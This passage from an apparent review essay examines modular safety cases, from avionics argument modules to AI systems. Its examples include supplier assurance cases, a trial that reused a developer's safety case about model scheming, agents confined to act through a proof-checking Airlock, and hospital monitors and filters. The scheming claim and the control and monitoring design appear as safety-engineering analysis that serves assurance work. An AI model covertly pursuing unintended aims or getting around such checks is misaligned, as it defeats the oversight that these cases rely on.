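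Pygott's generic argument, which Kelly includes as an appendix, gives an example of such emergent behaviour. Suppose an avionics system moves work away from any processor that appears to have failed. During start-up, a fast process might report a slower one as failed only because the slower one hasn't begun to communicate. The system could use up much of its spare capacity this way before any real fault occurs. Neither process is faulty, and separate arguments about the two could easily miss the problem.

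Kelly replies that a modular argument can consider several components together. Combinations and interactions need their own modules, as in his four-module example. His avionics architecture also has a module for start-up and shut-down, where engineers could deal with Pygott's problem. Bate and Kelly add that dividing the reasoning into modules does not mean assuming that the system's parts behave independently.

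This answers the claim that modular safety cases can't deal with the whole system, but it doesn't ensure that engineers will think of every dangerous interaction. Graydon and Bate describe a car whose speed control and stability control have separate contracts, where the developers could overlook how the two interact on a slippery road. An interaction module helps only if someone has thought to ask how the parts interact in such conditions.

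Kelly cautions in a footnote that separate reasoning is only as sound as the parts are independent in the actual system. If two applications share memory without effective protection, the interaction argument has to cover everything each could do to the other's data.

### Four conditions for composition

None of these authors gives a single list of the conditions under which a composed argument holds. Their requirements can be summarised as four conditions, in addition to a sound argument within each module:

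1. **The claims match.** Every goal that needs support from another module receives it from goals that are at least as strong and cover the same scope.
2. **The contexts can hold together.** All the modules' assumptions and operating conditions can be true at once, and each offered goal holds throughout the conditions in which another module needs it.
3. **The dependencies are complete.** The modules declare everything on which their guarantees rely, and each dependency leads to adequate support without a loop.
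4. **Interactions are argued or excluded.** For every way in which the parts could affect one another, engineers have either argued that the effect is acceptable or shown that the design prevents it.

Engineers can check much of the first two conditions by comparing the modules. The other two also concern undocumented dependencies and interactions, so engineers have to examine the assembled system as well.

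## Composing safety cases for AI systems with several components

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as combinations of models, traditional software, hardware and human operators. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient notes may also need a filter on what staff enter, a monitor on what the model writes, tools that fetch records, and sometimes other AI agents. Several companies may supply these parts, so the hospital may lack some of the evidence it needs to show that the whole system is safe.

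An aircraft manufacturer that buys an operating system has a similar problem, but it can keep using the version it certified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may change an AI model without notifying the companies that use it.

### Suppliers' cases and argument modules

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes a scheme, from the German ExamAI project, for building on suppliers' safety cases for autonomous machinery. Each supplier's case lists what its component guarantees and what it requires from other components. The manufacturer then checks that the guarantees and requirements fit together, much as the avionics engineers did with dependency-guarantee relationships.

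Adler and Klaes give the example of a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. It guarantees correct output if its input is free of certain failures, and the safety case for the component that provides the input can cover that demand. Some demands cannot be met by any component. For example, an infrared camera detects a worker only if the worker's body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. To implement the scheme, Adler and Klaes suggest a "Digital Dependability Identity", a machine-readable assurance case linked to the hazard analysis and fault models behind it. The scheme uses the idea of a module interface but does not depend on GSN modules or contracts.

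The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in March 2025, does use GSN modules. (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) It has four kinds:

| Module | Subject of the argument |
| --- | --- |
| AI ethics | Whether the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed |
| AI system safety | The hazards of the whole system in its setting, and controls such as monitoring and human oversight |
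| Purpose-specific model safety | The data, requirements and performance of a model trained for one task |
| General-purpose model safety | The dangerous capabilities and safeguards of a model that many systems may use |

One or more system modules support the ethics module, and one or more model modules support each system module. A purpose-specific module can also rely on a general-purpose one, for example when a company adapts a general language model to a medical task.

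This division lets engineers move some of the burden of proof between modules. In one of the paper's examples, an AI component stabilises a drone in flight, and a separate monitor limits sudden changes of direction. With the monitor, engineers may not need to prove as much in the argument for the AI component. However, the modules are templates that developers still have to fill in. The overall pattern links them directly, without contract modules, so developers also have to show that the modules' contexts are compatible.

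Lee and colleagues use the word "module" more loosely. From a review of 112 studies, they derived reusable templates made of claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns for recurring problems. One is for keeping a safety case valid through updates, and another is for comparing an AI system with an existing process when there is no agreed correct answer. A chatbot's safety case might combine several patterns, which Lee and colleagues say engineers could update independently. But these modules are blocks of argument without Kelly's declared interface, and the paper does not join them with GSN contracts.

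The case study also does not test how modules fit together, because it applies only one pattern. In a government pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers who score tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, reviews were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with GPT-4o and one human, and 3.0% of the time with two humans. This result supports a claim about consistency, but not the claim that modules can be updated independently.

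### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse a real developer's safety case for a fictional customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

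Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for 12 weeks, with a team leader and the developer of the method they were testing. They played the safety experts who write RobotCorp's case and the manager who decides on it. They were mainly testing a way to show that decision-makers understand a safety case, so the findings about reuse are a by-product.

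The team started from Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. That case claimed that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm in this way when Google used it internally. The team tried to use it as a **component safety case**, meaning a case for a part, written for use in the safety cases of larger systems. Three things limited the reuse:

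- **Setting.** The claim covered only Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight of the model.
- **Size of harm.** Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit for financial harm was $10 million, a hundred times lower.
- **Soundness.** Google DeepMind and the outside reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved. The reviewers also found that the tests gave only weak support for the claims about what the model could not do.

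The oversight is the most instructive of these for modular safety cases. Barrett and colleagues observe that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". In Kelly's terms, the oversight was part of the context of the claim, and it did not transfer with the component. They conclude that the case was an argument about controls around the model, although it was presented as an argument about the model's lack of ability.

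The team then narrowed the proposal from general use of the model to a coding agent for product development, and added safeguards around the agent and the robots. They also changed the manager's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. They had gathered no evidence that the new controls would work, so the trial does not show that RobotCorp could use the agent safely. By the end, they planned to remove the part of the argument they had taken from Google DeepMind.

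Google DeepMind's claim did not cover customers' deployments, so the failed reuse is weak evidence against component safety cases in general. It does show that a safety case for a developer's own use of a model can be a poor substitute for a component safety case.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases with **safety application conditions**. These state the assumptions under which the component's claim holds and what the customer must do to satisfy them. The term comes from the railway standard EN 50129. The automotive standard ISO 26262 has similar "assumptions of use" for parts that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe how their models can fail, and to tie test results to an identified configuration so that customers can manage changes.

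With such conditions, RobotCorp would have known at the outset that the claim depended on a certain kind of oversight. But the conditions would not have provided that oversight, strengthened the claim to cover a $10 million loss or resolved the objections. The authors also doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models are unable to cause harm. A case based on a model's alignment, meaning that it would not try to cause harm, could serve customers equally well, but the authors know of no such case.

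### Composed guarantees for AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most precise account of composition. Its "contract" is a formal agreement about what an AI agent may do, not a record that links GSN modules. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most 2,000 euros. Before the agent can use a tool, such as one that books a hotel, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

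The tools come in "capability modules", which combine software with a description of its possible effects and guarantees about them. A payment module, for instance, can guarantee that its register lists every payment instruction ever sent. The guarantee holds if only one routine can send instructions or change the register, and that routine always records an instruction before sending it. A booking module can guarantee that every entry in its log is a genuine response from the booking service.

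Ciliberto and colleagues prove that such guarantees still hold in combination if the modules' effects are compatible. For example, while the booking tool runs, nothing may happen to the payment module that its guarantees don't allow for. This is rely-guarantee reasoning, to which Kelly compared his interface. For each new combination, engineers must check compatibility but don't have to prove the payment and booking guarantees again.

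They also have to check the contract as a whole. Suppose the agent can pay through two providers, and each module guarantees that spending through its provider stays within a recorded limit, *b*₁ or *b*₂. Together, these guarantees keep the agent within the family's budget *B* only if *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ *B*. Two limits of 2,000 euros would each look acceptable alone but together allow the agent to spend 4,000.

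New records need checking too. If engineers add a register of completed purchases, an entry could mean that the hotel issued a confirmation, which remains true after a cancellation. But if it means the hotel is still holding the room, a cancellation makes the entry false even though nobody has changed the register.

The proofs depend on assumptions about real services. The authors organise these assumptions in an assurance case, though not with GSN modules. The parties may prove an assumption from more basic ones, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. For instance, a hotel might be responsible for honouring its reservations.

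This approach is better at controlling an agent's actions than the quality of its judgement. The travel contract allows only hotels that a chosen AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock can enforce the rule, but the parties have to decide whether to rely on the rating.

### How the proposals meet the conditions for composition

A composed argument needs matching claims, compatible contexts, complete dependencies, and interactions that engineers have addressed in the argument or ruled out. Each proposal helps more with some of these requirements than with others.

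| Condition | Most direct treatment | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims match | Adler and Klaes compare guarantees with demands | The supplier may offer a weaker claim than the customer needs, as in the RobotCorp trial |
| Contexts can hold together | Barrett and colleagues propose safety application conditions | The customer may be unable to meet them |
| Dependencies are complete | Ciliberto and colleagues trace each guarantee to its assumptions and record how the parties handle them | Nobody can take responsibility for an assumption that nobody noticed |
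| Interactions are argued or excluded | Ciliberto and colleagues require compatible effects; Habli and colleagues provide a system module | The proofs cover only effects in the model, and developers still have to write the system argument |

Lee and colleagues' patterns are more useful for writing the argument within a module than for meeting these conditions. Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to meeting all four, but they address tools whose permitted effects engineers can specify precisely. It is much harder to specify every acceptable summary of a patient's notes.

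### What modularity offers AI developers and their customers

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the hospital knows its patients, staff and procedures, so neither is well placed to write the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues see the lack of component safety cases as a major structural problem, because a general-purpose model may have millions of downstream deployers, and without a component case they must each develop their own arguments about controlling it. One good component case could save much of that repeated work.

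Composition may also be the only way to reach a demanding safety target. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest level in a common industrial scheme allows a safety function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Machine learning models for common classification tasks are wrong once in every 10 to 1,000 classifications. A safety case can't close this gap with the model alone, so it needs an argument about how the model works with other safeguards.

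Modularity also makes components easier to replace. Ciliberto and colleagues show that engineers can justify the tools once and then change the agent without making a new argument about the tools' effects each time, provided the system isolates the agent so that it can act only through the Airlock.

### Unclear boundaries and changing context

These benefits depend on boundaries that may be hard to draw. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a proposal to split safety cases into separate parts, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. They fear that the system would then no longer be evaluated as a whole. Habli also co-wrote the BIG argument, which is modular. The two positions are compatible if a system-level argument connects the parts, but separate cases without one would be open to the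 criticism.

It can also be unclear which component provides a safeguard. Lee and colleagues distinguish a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests from a filter that blocks them. If a developer tests a model behind a filter and a customer then uses the model without the filter, the claim that the model refuses dangerous requests may not hold, because the filter may have blocked requests that the model would have answered.

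Context is a more serious difficulty, because customers change it in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues say that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the way people work with a model strongly affect its behaviour, and conclude that engineers can't assess the model's safety separately from the surrounding system. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that modules can be updated independently. If a hospital rewrites its instructions to the model, the developer's test results may no longer apply, even though the developer has changed nothing.

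Safety application conditions could limit which instructions customers may use. But narrow limits would make a general-purpose model less useful, and broad limits would require the developer to show that its claim holds in many more situations than it can test.

### Harm from interactions

Even with clear boundaries, safeguards can interfere with one another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for mapping who or what controls each process and examining how their commands and feedback could lead to harm. Mylius argues that filters, monitors, identity checks and incident procedures could interact in ways that engineers would miss if they analysed each one separately. In a hospital, for example, a privacy filter and a dose monitor could both work as specified and an overdose could still go unnoticed,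 because the filter removes the patient's weight from the notes and the monitor needs that weight to recognise the overdose.

Kelly's reply to such cases, that interactions can have their own module, also applies to AI systems. Engineers still have to find the interactions, and STPA gives them a systematic way to look. Mylius cites a pilot on service reliability at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot did not study AI safety, and Mylius does not measure how often AI safeguards interfere with one another. STPA is therefore better seen as a way to supply content for a modular safety case than as a reason to reject one.

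### An invented example: checking doses

In an invented example, a hospital's model gives a wrong dose in 1% of its summaries, and two automatic checks from different suppliers each miss 10% of those errors. The hospital wants to know how often a wrong dose gets past both checks.

If the two checks miss errors independently, the rate of wrong doses is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 summary in 10,000. If they always miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing, and the rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the second check misses a fraction *q* of the errors the first missed, the rate is 0.001 × *q*. To keep wrong doses below 1 in 5,000 summaries, the hospital would need *q* below 0.2.

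The suppliers' separate safety cases can't show whether the two checks miss the same errors. If each supplier tests its check on 1,000 wrong summaries, each will find about 100 misses either way. The hospital has to run both checks on the same 1,000 wrong summaries. About 10 errors will get past both checks if the misses are independent, and about 100 if they coincide fully. The misses could plausibly coincide if both suppliers built their checks on the same model, or if both checks read the same incorrect patient record. The test belongs in a module about the interaction between the checks.

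Now suppose the hospital replaces the model with one that gives a wrong dose in only 0.5% of summaries, half as often as before. The system could still become more dangerous if the remaining errors are subtler. If each check misses 40% of them, and the misses are independent, wrong doses get past both checks in 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0008 of summaries, or 8 in 10,000. That is eight times the original model's rate under the same assumption, even though neither check has changed.

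| Guarantee | Evidence needed for the new model |
| --- | --- |
| How often the model gives a wrong dose | New tests |
| How often each check misses an error | New tests on the new model's errors, unless the guarantee already covers errors from any model |
| How often both checks miss the same error | A new joint test |
| No summary reaches a doctor without passing both checks | None, if the new model has no way around the checks |
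| The hospital meets the conditions for using the model | A new comparison, because the new supplier's conditions may differ |

A check could have a guarantee that holds for any model. For example, it might compare the dose in each summary with the prescription record and block any mismatch. But it would still need to recognise the dose in the text. If it detects only doses in milligrams, it may miss a wrong dose that the new model writes in grams.

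The distinction between actions and content explains why the 2026 proposals seem to disagree about replacing the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues' argument about tools can stay the same when the agent changes, because the Airlock limits the actions of any agent. The RobotCorp case depends partly on what the agent writes, so it requires new validation before a replacement agent may add code to the company's products, even if the change is only from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical Gemini 2.6.
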